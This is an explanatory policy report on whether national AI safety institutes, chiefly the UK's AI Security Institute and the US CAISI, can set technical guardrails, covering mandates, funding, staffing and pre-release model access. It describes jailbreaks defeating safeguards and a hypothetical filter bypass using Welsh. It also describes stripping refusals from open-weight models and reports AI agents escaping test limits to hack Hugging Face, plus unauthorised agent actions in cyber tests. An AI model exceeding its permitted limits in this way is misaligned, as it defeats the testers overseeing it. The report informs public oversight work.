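# Whether national AI safety institutes can set technical guardrails

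## What a national AI safety institute is, and what setting a guardrail would mean

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most advanced AI models and advises on how to keep them from causing harm. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). About ten governments have such an institute or something close to it, and Australia's is among the most recent. Staff test models, sometimes before public release, and report their findings to the developer and to their own government.

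Whether a national AI safety institute can set guardrails for AI depends heavily on what "set" and "guardrail" mean. "Guardrail" has a technical sense and a legal one, and "setting" one could mean anything from finding a flaw in one company's filter to making a rule that every company must obey.

### Frontier models and their guardrails

The institutes concentrate on frontier models. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to companies' safety policies, defines these as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A model that met this definition in 2023 is far behind the frontier now, so test results go out of date quickly and an institute needs access to each new generation. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, acknowledges that the term is contested.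 It also includes some narrow systems (ones that do a single task) in the institute's scope, where the potential for harm is high.

A technical guardrail, or safeguard, is a measure built into or around a model to prevent harmful behaviour or misuse. The most familiar is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on requests it should refuse, such as how to make a nerve agent, paired with suitable refusals. An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer on its way to the user and blocks it if the model has started to give such instructions anyway. Account monitoring looks for signs of misuse over days or weeks. One question about the software in a hospital's network is unremarkable, but if a single account asks 400 in a week, the company may investigate and close the account.

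Safeguards fail, sometimes easily. In 2023 the British institute and the firm Faculty AI tried to get past the safeguards of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that basic prompting worked immediately and that more sophisticated jailbreaks (techniques for slipping past safeguards) took a couple of hours. In some cases, the safeguards never triggered.

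Safeguards such as filters and account monitoring normally run on the developer's own computers. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the download doesn't include these safeguards. With some further training, the person who downloads the model can often remove its refusals as well. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes such models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.

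The title of that report uses "guardrails" mostly in the other sense, to mean a legal duty on those who build or use AI, such as a duty to tell the authorities about a serious incident. Participants in the Australian debate often use the word this way. Technical and legal guardrails can exist without each other. The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, yet the models on sale there have filters. A legislature could also require "adequate safeguards" without specifying how a filter should work.

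### Institute, standards body, regulator

A research and testing institute can hire experts, buy computing time, test the models it can get access to, and publish the results or pass them on. When the UK government founded its institute, it said in a paper that the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute's three jobs were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The paper defined an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, not a pass/fail test. A few months later, the AI Safety Institute called itself a "secondary check" and said its feedback to developers came with no warranty of accuracy.

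In 2023, ministers gave several reasons for the state to pay for testing, even though it would leave the decisions to companies. Developers had no common standard for their own safety research. Companies carried out most evaluations of their own leading models, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge. This last reason seems the strongest, since a university laboratory cannot judge whether a model's advice about a weapon is correct if the facts are classified.

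A standards body writes down agreed ways of making and measuring things. The American one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which dates from 1901. The Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System* describes it as a non-regulatory agency within the Department of Commerce. The legal functions NIST lists include working with industry and other governments on "standard practices, codes, specifications, and voluntary consensus standards", and advising government and industry on technical problems. NIST can convene people, draft a text and publish it, but it cannot make anyone comply. According to an older NIST explanation of standards, compliance is voluntary unless a government regulator adopts the standard or refers to it.

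A regulator applies the law, and legislation normally gives it powers to demand information, inspect, order changes and impose penalties. The Commons committee listed ten gaps in the British system, and filling them would largely be the work of an AI regulator. MPs found, for example, no statutory power to get access to models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no required evidence of safety before release, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt deployment. UK AISI cannot fill these gaps. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill.

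The American institute is a testing centre inside a standards body. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), and its official NIST page now gives its name as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helping industry develop voluntary standards. None of these tasks comes with the power to compel a company.

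There are arguments for keeping the tester separate from the regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts, with researchers informing those decisions. A company will also probably show more to a tester that cannot fine it. But MPs made clear that as long as cooperation is voluntary, a company may withhold a new model from the testers until release day, fail to report an incident, or carry on as before when the institute judges a model less safe than the company does.

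### From a British taskforce to about ten institutes

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 and gave an initial £100 million. The taskforce's research team became the core of the institute. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the change on 26 October, according to the technology secretary's letter to the House of Lords, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). The institute launched on 2 November, at the end of an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The AI Security Institute has since counted 28 signatories to the summit's declaration, including the US and China. A second, smaller agreement was more useful to a testing body, because in it 11 countries and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on safety evaluations.

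By May 2024 the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes too, and the EU had set up an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. That month, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU stated their ambition to form a network of such bodies. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists them: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Leaders at Seoul also agreed a broader declaration, which left room for bodies with stronger powers than the British institute. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, supports new or larger safety institutes and other institutions "including supervisory bodies". Counts of the institutes vary with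 the definition. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number at ten besides the UK's, but they appear to take it from the Seoul signatories, and signing did not oblige a government to open an institute.

### Four things "setting a guardrail" could mean

Applied to a body of this kind, the phrase could mean:

1. finding a weakness in a developer's safeguards;
2. getting the developer to fix it;
3. writing a technical practice that developers adopt;
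4. making that practice compulsory.

The fair way to judge a national institute is to ask which of these it can do, and how reliably.

*Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that UK AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Fixing the vulnerabilities is harder to credit to an institute alone, because only the developer can change its model. In remarks that Computer Weekly reported, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used".

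Governments began writing down AI safety practices before the first institute opened. The UK government guide of October 2023 covered nine kinds of process, including testing models, securing them against theft, and preventing and monitoring misuse. The guide presented these as a potential menu and stressed that it did not mandate any particular combination. According to CEPA, the institute lacks the power to impose decisions on governments or companies.

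### One weakness, followed through all four

An invented case illustrates the differences. A company called Larkfield is three weeks from releasing a new model. The model's output filter is supposed to block instructions for making toxic chemicals. Testers at a national institute have early access and a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusal training, so the filter is the last safeguard. They send 200 dangerous requests, and the filter blocks 194 of the answers in English. When they ask for the same answers in Welsh, it blocks 31, because Larkfield trained the filter almost entirely on English text.

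A chemist still has to confirm that the Welsh answers are accurate enough to be dangerous. Once that is done, the institute has found a weakness. It needed no legal power to do so, but it did need Larkfield to give it access to the model before release. If the company had refused, the testers would have had to wait until release day.

The institute sends Larkfield its transcripts. Engineers there could retrain the filter on more languages, which might take two months. They could have software translate every answer into English before the check, which would slow the service down. Or they could make the model decline all chemistry questions in languages the filter handles badly, which would frustrate Welsh-speaking chemistry teachers. If Larkfield picks translation and the filter blocks 188 of the 200 Welsh requests on a second run, the institute will have the fix it wanted.

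Larkfield's managers might instead decide that very few people would ask for help with poisoning in Welsh, release the model on schedule and promise a patch later. The institute's staff can argue with them, and can warn ministers or publish the finding at some risk to their future access, but they cannot delay the release. Ministers were in much the same position in October 2026. Narayan had no AI law to invoke, so he appealed to developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

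Other companies' filters probably have the same weakness, so the institute drafts a practice, perhaps with a standards body. Under the draft, developers should test an output filter in every language the model writes well, record the share of dangerous answers it blocks in each, and not offer the model in any language where that share is far lower than in English. Three of the five leading developers adopt the practice, since it costs them little and reassures customers. A fourth thinks it excessive. The fifth releases open-weight models, for which the practice does little good because users can run them without the filter. The institute can improve its text and praise the companies that follow it, but the fourth developer can still decline to adopt the practice.

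Only a legislature that passes a law, or a regulator that already has suitable powers and adopts the practice, can bind that developer. A body without legal powers can do neither. If the law went far enough, a regulator could demand Larkfield's test records, order a repair, impose a fine or block a release. The institute's staff might run the tests, but on another body's authority. In practice, the institute's control ended earlier, at the second stage, when Larkfield's managers decided what to do about the transcripts.

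Territory also limits a government's power to compel AI firms. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that firms headquartered in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that in October the British government had tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems wherever the companies are based.

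## Mandate, staff and money of the UK and US institutes

Other governments have mostly copied either the British or the American design. The UK government set up its institute as a research directorate in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The US government put its institute in the standards agency, NIST, and later made it industry's main contact point for testing. Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. In 2026 the British institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and the White House took a growing part in running the American one.

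### What the British renaming changed

When the UK government announced the AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised to advance knowledge of AI safety by "carefully examining, evaluating, and testing new types of AI" (quoted in SC Magazine UK's *More Than a Name*). That wording did not limit which harms the institute would cover. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its scope. According to the government's press release, it would concentrate on the most serious risks and "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

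Ten days later, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave a softer account of the new name in a written statement to Parliament. He described it as a better fit for priorities the team had "always focussed on". He added that DSIT dealt with bias and discrimination elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which involves checking that AI products are trustworthy.

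The change also brought a criminal misuse team, which would research crime and security threats jointly with the Home Office, according to the statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). The statement also lists security partners, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

The institute gained no legal power. In an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, described the institute's role as building an evidence base about risks to inform government decisions. He also restated the government's view that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use.

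The renaming may not have narrowed the research much. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the new name as reflecting a broader mandate, which is hard to reconcile with a press release about what the institute would not do. But the research areas that the AI Security Institute lists give the OECD's description some support. They include cyber misuse and safeguards, but also alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee a system that doesn't), AI's influence on people's views, and how society copes as AI spreads. A body concerned only with crime and defence would have little reason to study the last two.

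### The American brief

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) says the US AI Safety Institute's job under President Biden was to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced its conversion into US CAISI in June 2025. The full title of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

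MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But the same announcement committed the centre to keeping commercial AI secure by national security standards. In an opinion piece published the next day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" and saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

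The centre's brief has grown considerably in other directions, according to its current task list at NIST. Staff are to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models and follow the state of international competition. They are also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help ensure US dominance of international standards. Their safety work is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

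In March 2026, NIST (2026) condensed this into five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of US AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting US AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment is much like the old institute's job.

A second renaming in the autumn mainly changed vocabulary. The US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains that President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The centre's name changed to match.

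### Critics and defenders of the narrowing

Objections came quickly in Britain. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on making data and AI serve society, had expressed disappointment. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It warned that the cyber vulnerabilities of such systems create security risks. The partnership also matters for testing, because staff who work alongside a system's users may find it harder to tell them that the system isn't ready.

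Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, answered that its focus "from the start has been on security". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported a similar defence of the American change, that it continued a core mission supported by both parties. This defence has some merit, because the Biden administration created the US institute, which went on testing models under a new name for Biden's successor. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to MeriTalk. The narrower brief may well have been necessary for it to survive, though that is hard to prove.

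A narrow remit also makes practical sense for the British institute, which has about 200 staff. Universities and charities can study bias in a hiring tool without a security clearance, but the state has to run tests that depend on classified facts. The British argument for a narrow remit is weakest where it relies on Kyle's assurance that DSIT would deal with bias elsewhere. Ministers abolished DSIT in July 2026, and their fact sheet on the change does not name the Fairness Innovation Challenge or the assurance work.

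The American centre's bigger problem is that it now has to help sell American models as well as judge how dangerous they are. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out the case for giving the centre more money in 2027. Its first reason is innovation, global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and its second is testing. A sound test that produced a damaging report on an American model would make the model harder to sell, and the mandate gives staff no guidance on which job takes priority.

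The word "demonstrable" also favours dangers that a tester can already show, such as help with a cyberattack, over more speculative ones. Job advertisements from the UK's AI Security Institute, such as *Transformative AI Engagement Officer*, list loss of control of AI among the risks it studies, but the American task list does not. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past their test limits and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. This made loss of control at least partly a demonstrable risk, so leaving it out is harder to defend than it was in 2025. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked ministers about the incident in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

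### Who runs them, and from where

The British institute has had three heads in three years. Oliver Ilott, a founding director, came from the Prime Minister's private office and moved up in August 2025 to oversee AI policy at DSIT, including the institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director. The choice appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

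In August 2026 Henry de Zoete became director and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete is a technology founder and government adviser who had helped set up the institute. UKTN also reported that Nate Burnikell was joining as chief strategy officer, although Burnikell had already been head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later deputy director of the institute's research unit, according to the UK government's biography, *Nate Burnikell*. By 30 November the institute was calling both of them its directors, in the heading of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

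Two equal co-leaders run the UK's AI Security Institute. According to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, the director is responsible for policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer is responsible for the science. That seems sensible for a body that needs the respect of both engineers and intelligence officers.

Another senior figure, Jade Leung, links the institute to the Prime Minister. In August 2025 the Prime Minister chose Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and a former leader of OpenAI's governance team, as a new AI adviser. Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, reported that Leung would split the week between Downing Street and the institute. In September 2026 Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr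 Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, broke up DSIT in July 2026, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced in one sentence that the UK institute would move to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new IT, aligning salaries and lost productivity, and DSIT had only just recovered from its own creation. Dunlop also pointed out that the AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments.

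The institute itself probably lost less than the rest of DSIT, since it is now closer to the Prime Minister. But as a unit in the Cabinet Office, it will find it difficult to stay out of the argument over regulation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

The American centre had a much worse year. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then chose Chris Fall instead. Burns was still going through onboarding at the time, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. According to the Associated Press account in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the department hired and fired a director within days.

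Fall had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at the research non-profit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned as director after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

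Control of the centre has meanwhile shifted towards the White House. In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. Both facts come from Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

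In November two former officials told the Associated Press, anonymously, that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP they feared political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought the move might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The critics' worry is harder to dismiss because the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August Congress began asking why it had stopped.

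Being part of a standards agency rather than a ministry gave the US institute's testers less protection than one would expect, because the Commerce Department could still choose the director, remove them and divide up the management. NIST's long experience of working with industry did suit a body that depends on goodwill. The British institute lacked the protection of a standards agency but did better, because three successive prime ministers kept it going and its funding held up. A government choosing between the two designs should probably worry less about the parent body than about who can remove the director and who decides whether results are published.

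In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the American centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a commerce secretary would find it harder to remake the centre simply by announcing a change. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

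### Money and computing

In mid-2026 the British institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year, plus "long-term resourcing commitments". Some of its spending goes to outsiders. It lists more than £15 million in grants on its website, and according to the June advertisement, one programme, the Alignment Project, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams.

The institute also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing in the UK's public research machines. It shares this equipment with other researchers, so the equipment's value is not part of the institute's budget. Priority access lets testers run long experiments without buying all the computing time commercially.

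In October 2026 the UK government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of its current funding, but the yearly comparison below leaves it out because the sum has no stated period.

The American figures are far smaller. The 2026 fiscal year spending law guaranteed NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement but capped the centre's funding at $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST's budget office puts the centre's funding slightly higher, at $11.0 million, and the administration has asked Congress to raise it to $28.0 million for 2027.

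The budget containing that request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House's version was slightly lower, at $725.4 million. The House total doesn't show how much the centre would get. In November the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money per year | £66m (about $89m) | $11.0m |
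| Technical staff | over 100 | no figure in NIST's budget presentation |
| Money per technical employee | up to £660,000 (about $890,000) | unknown |
| Planned increase | £120m, period not stated | to $28.0m in fiscal 2027, if Congress agrees |
| Computing | priority access to over £1.5bn of public machines | no separate line in NIST's budget presentation |

The currency conversion uses the exchange rate implied by the report of the £120 million. There is no head count for the American centre to compare directly, but at the British rate of spending per technical employee, its money would pay for about 12 technical staff now, and about 32 if Congress grants the full request.

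The £660,000 is the institute's whole budget divided by the number of its technical staff, not a salary. The institute employs roughly as many people again in policy, operations and security. The American figure understates the centre's resources, because its staff work with other parts of NIST and with the Departments of Defense and Energy. But even the requested $28 million would be less than a third of the British budget. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

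### Hiring engineers into the civil service

The UK's AI Security Institute could do little with most of its money without people who can build and attack frontier models, and nearly all of those people work for the companies. The institute's recruitment pages at first listed over 30 technical staff, and the number passed 100 by mid-2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes the institute's growth as "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years.

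The UK civil service normally hires by open competition. A department advertises the post and puts candidates through a process designed to be fair to all of them, which takes much longer than hiring at AI companies. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) notes that candidates in this field are used to going from application to onboarding in about a week. In 2024 the UK institute asked for help from the Commission, which enforces fair competition for government jobs.

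Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act already lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition where the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT argued that it had to build the team quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission then tried out "Class Approvals". It set conditions for a type of role and how to fill it, including technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute could recruit a small number of people under those conditions. Commission staff monitored the results and, once satisfied, let the institute use the method more widely. Other organisations have since taken it up.

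This may be the most useful part of the British design for another government to copy. It needed no new statute, and the regulator kept its oversight. One weakness is transparency. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, which are senior grades, so the public will probably never see most of the engineers' appointments.

The UK institute can't match AI companies on pay. Its June 2026 advertisement for a director offered a salary of £100,000 to £162,500, plus an employer's pension contribution of 28.97%. A junior policy post paid £40,415 to £48,620. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that the institute has been effective at bringing top technical talent into government, despite paying less than the private sector.

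Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, also says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that people are attracted by work with a mission. But Wallich says the civil service's rigid promotion structures frustrate people, and that its name-blind applications and standard interview panels, though well meant, can make it harder to spot someone with a rare technical skill. Wallich adds that security clearance is slow and can keep experts who haven't lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings.

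The clearance problem gets worse as the institute moves closer to the security services, because more of its work will involve secrets and many of the people best able to do it have built their careers in California. The rules for the director's post, for example, list British, Irish and Commonwealth nationals, several groups of Europeans with residence rights and some Turkish nationals, but not Americans as such.

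Secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed time, are another way to get scarce skills. Beaumont's time as interim director was much like a secondment, since GCHQ supplied a senior AI specialist who later returned. The partnership with the American institute also provided for transfers of experts. Appointments exempt from open competition are somewhat similar, because the Commission describes them as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period.

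### Departures and conflicts of interest

Because staff are appointed for fixed periods, people leave, and the evidence on how many do is mostly anecdotal. Wallich went to the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit that works on AI safety. Brigit Goebelbecker left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation after two years of working with the executive team. Neither went to a company whose models the institute tests, but two cases are little evidence of what the engineers do next. The institute's leaders seem to expect some turnover in senior posts, since the advertisement for the new director included a three-year stay as an expectation rather than a term of the contract. The Associated Press mentions departures from the American centre but doesn't count them.

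This kind of hiring makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Leung also came from OpenAI. The government wanted them because they know how the companies build and test their models. A sceptic would ask whether staff judging a former employer's safeguards still hold shares in it or hope to return.

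The clearest public dispute concerns ARIA, another public agency, which funds ambitious research. Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor as the Prime Minister's AI adviser, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic while staying on as ARIA's chair. In the letter of September 2026, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked ministers whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person sit out the affected decisions.

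Conflicts of interest are harder to handle at the institute than at ARIA. An ARIA chair can leave the room when a grant to an Anthropic project comes up, but an institute chief scientist who had to stand aside from every test of a former employer's models would miss a large part of the job, because only a handful of companies build the models the institute tests.

The rules on which jobs officials can take after leaving government may change soon. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review of the Business Appointment Rules, which cover senior civil servants and special advisers, and recommended modernising them. Strict rules would protect the institute's independence but put off engineers, who might accept a pay cut for two years though not a long ban on returning to industry. Requiring staff to disclose shareholdings and briefly barring them from working on a former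 employer's models would probably deter fewer recruits.

Burns's brief selection in Washington raised the same issue. Burns was one of the few people qualified to run such tests because of a laboratory background. The Commerce Department thanked Burns for being willing to serve but chose someone whose career had been in government science and at a research non-profit.

### The partnership of April 2024

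The two institutes tried early on to compensate for each other's gaps. In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding, which DSIT described as a plan to jointly develop tests for the most advanced models. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* says the two sides agreed to test models jointly, share research insights and access to models, and enable transfers of expert staff.

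Both signatories have since changed. The American centre is now mandated to represent US interests abroad and resist foreign regulation, and it has renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It can hardly lend many experts while it lacks a permanent director and the White House is taking its senior officials. It has also stopped publishing research, so outsiders can no longer tell how much the two bodies still exchange. Some technical common ground remains in Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri report is used in the US.

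Shared access to models has fared worst. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the British went without access for 17 days. The memorandum gave the UK little recourse, because such documents are not normally legally binding and the White House had addressed its request to the companies, which had never signed the memorandum.

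## Getting access to models before release

Neither the British nor the American institute has a legal right to see a model before its release. Both depend on agreements with developers, and some agreements give testers far more access than others.

### What a tester needs from the developer

Once a model is on sale, an institute can test what any customer can get out of it. To learn more, it needs time to test the model before release, a version with reduced safeguards, technical help, information about training and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

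The longer testers have with a model, the more they can conclude from a clean result. In two days a team can run automated question sets and try known jailbreaks. If nothing turns up, it can conclude only that the model has no obvious hole. Finding out whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack takes weeks, because people have to build the tasks, run them repeatedly and read the transcripts. Early access also gives the developer a chance to act on the results. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a later review can still uncover problems, but too late for the company to change safeguards before launch.

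Testing a version with reduced safeguards lets testers measure what a model can do separately from what its safeguards block. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester can't tell whether it could. With refusals and filters off, the tester can find out and estimate how much harm would follow if someone broke the safeguards or stole the model. Tests of the ordinary version then show how hard the safeguards are to break.

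Testing a version with reduced safeguards reveals little about ordinary use, however. In cyber tests during the summer of 2026, UK AISI turned off the providers' cyber safeguards and gave AI agents access to the internet. Ticong reports that the testers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of these actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute cautioned that the setup did not reflect commercial use. The result is good evidence that the model can take unauthorised actions, but it does not show how often paying customers would encounter them.

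Technical help from the developer keeps testers from mistaking their own errors for a model's weakness. Suppose a model fails 40 hacking tasks because the testers' software cuts off every command after 30 seconds. One of the developer's engineers might spot the problem in an afternoon. Without that engineer, the institute could report that the model is poor at hacking.

Information about training lets testers check whether the model has already seen their questions, which would inflate its score. Testers who know how the safeguards work can learn more from a failed attack, since a filter that stops them will probably stop most outsiders. The AI Security Institute has credited Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it "non-public tooling and safeguard details". According to Ticong, Anthropic described in September 2025 giving government researchers systems at several stages of development, along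 with data from its classifiers (programs that sort harmful requests from harmless ones). Anthropic changed some of its defences in response to what the researchers found.

If a developer can veto a tester's report, readers will see mostly flattering results. When no report appears, they can't tell whether the test found no problems or the developer blocked publication. A tester that can't publish freely can still be useful to the developer and to ministers, but other governments and customers have to take its word.

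### The voluntary agreements

The American institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements continued in revised form after the change of administration. In May 2026, a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called them "ongoing" and said they reflected "updated MOUs".

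On 5 May 2026 the centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. Developers "frequently" provide models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts.

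The same announcement reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, so developers did hand models over before release. But the agreements cover work both before and after release, and NIST did not say how many evaluations took place in each period. It also didn't report how long the testers had or how often a developer changed something as a result.

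Britain's pre-release access dates from the agreement on safety evaluations at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Anthropic and OpenAI have since worked with the British and American institutes to find and fix vulnerabilities, and both companies have published accounts of this work. The arrangement worked well for most of three years, and UK AISI tested some models that few people outside the companies had seen.

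### The June 2026 order

President Trump made early access more formal with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. By the same deadline, the departments had to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days.

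The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before public release. Developers and the government choose those partners together. The threshold also depends only on cyber ability, so a model that is dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking might not be covered.

The length of the window was a compromise. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The draft also left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. The signed order includes the secretary, acting through NIST's director, but only as someone to consult. Although US CAISI was already industry's main contact for testing, the President gave an intelligence agency the decision on which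 models count.

The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, a Mondaq article by lawyers, nevertheless suggests that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July CNBC's sources also disputed the word "voluntary". By then, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners that received their most powerful cyber models.

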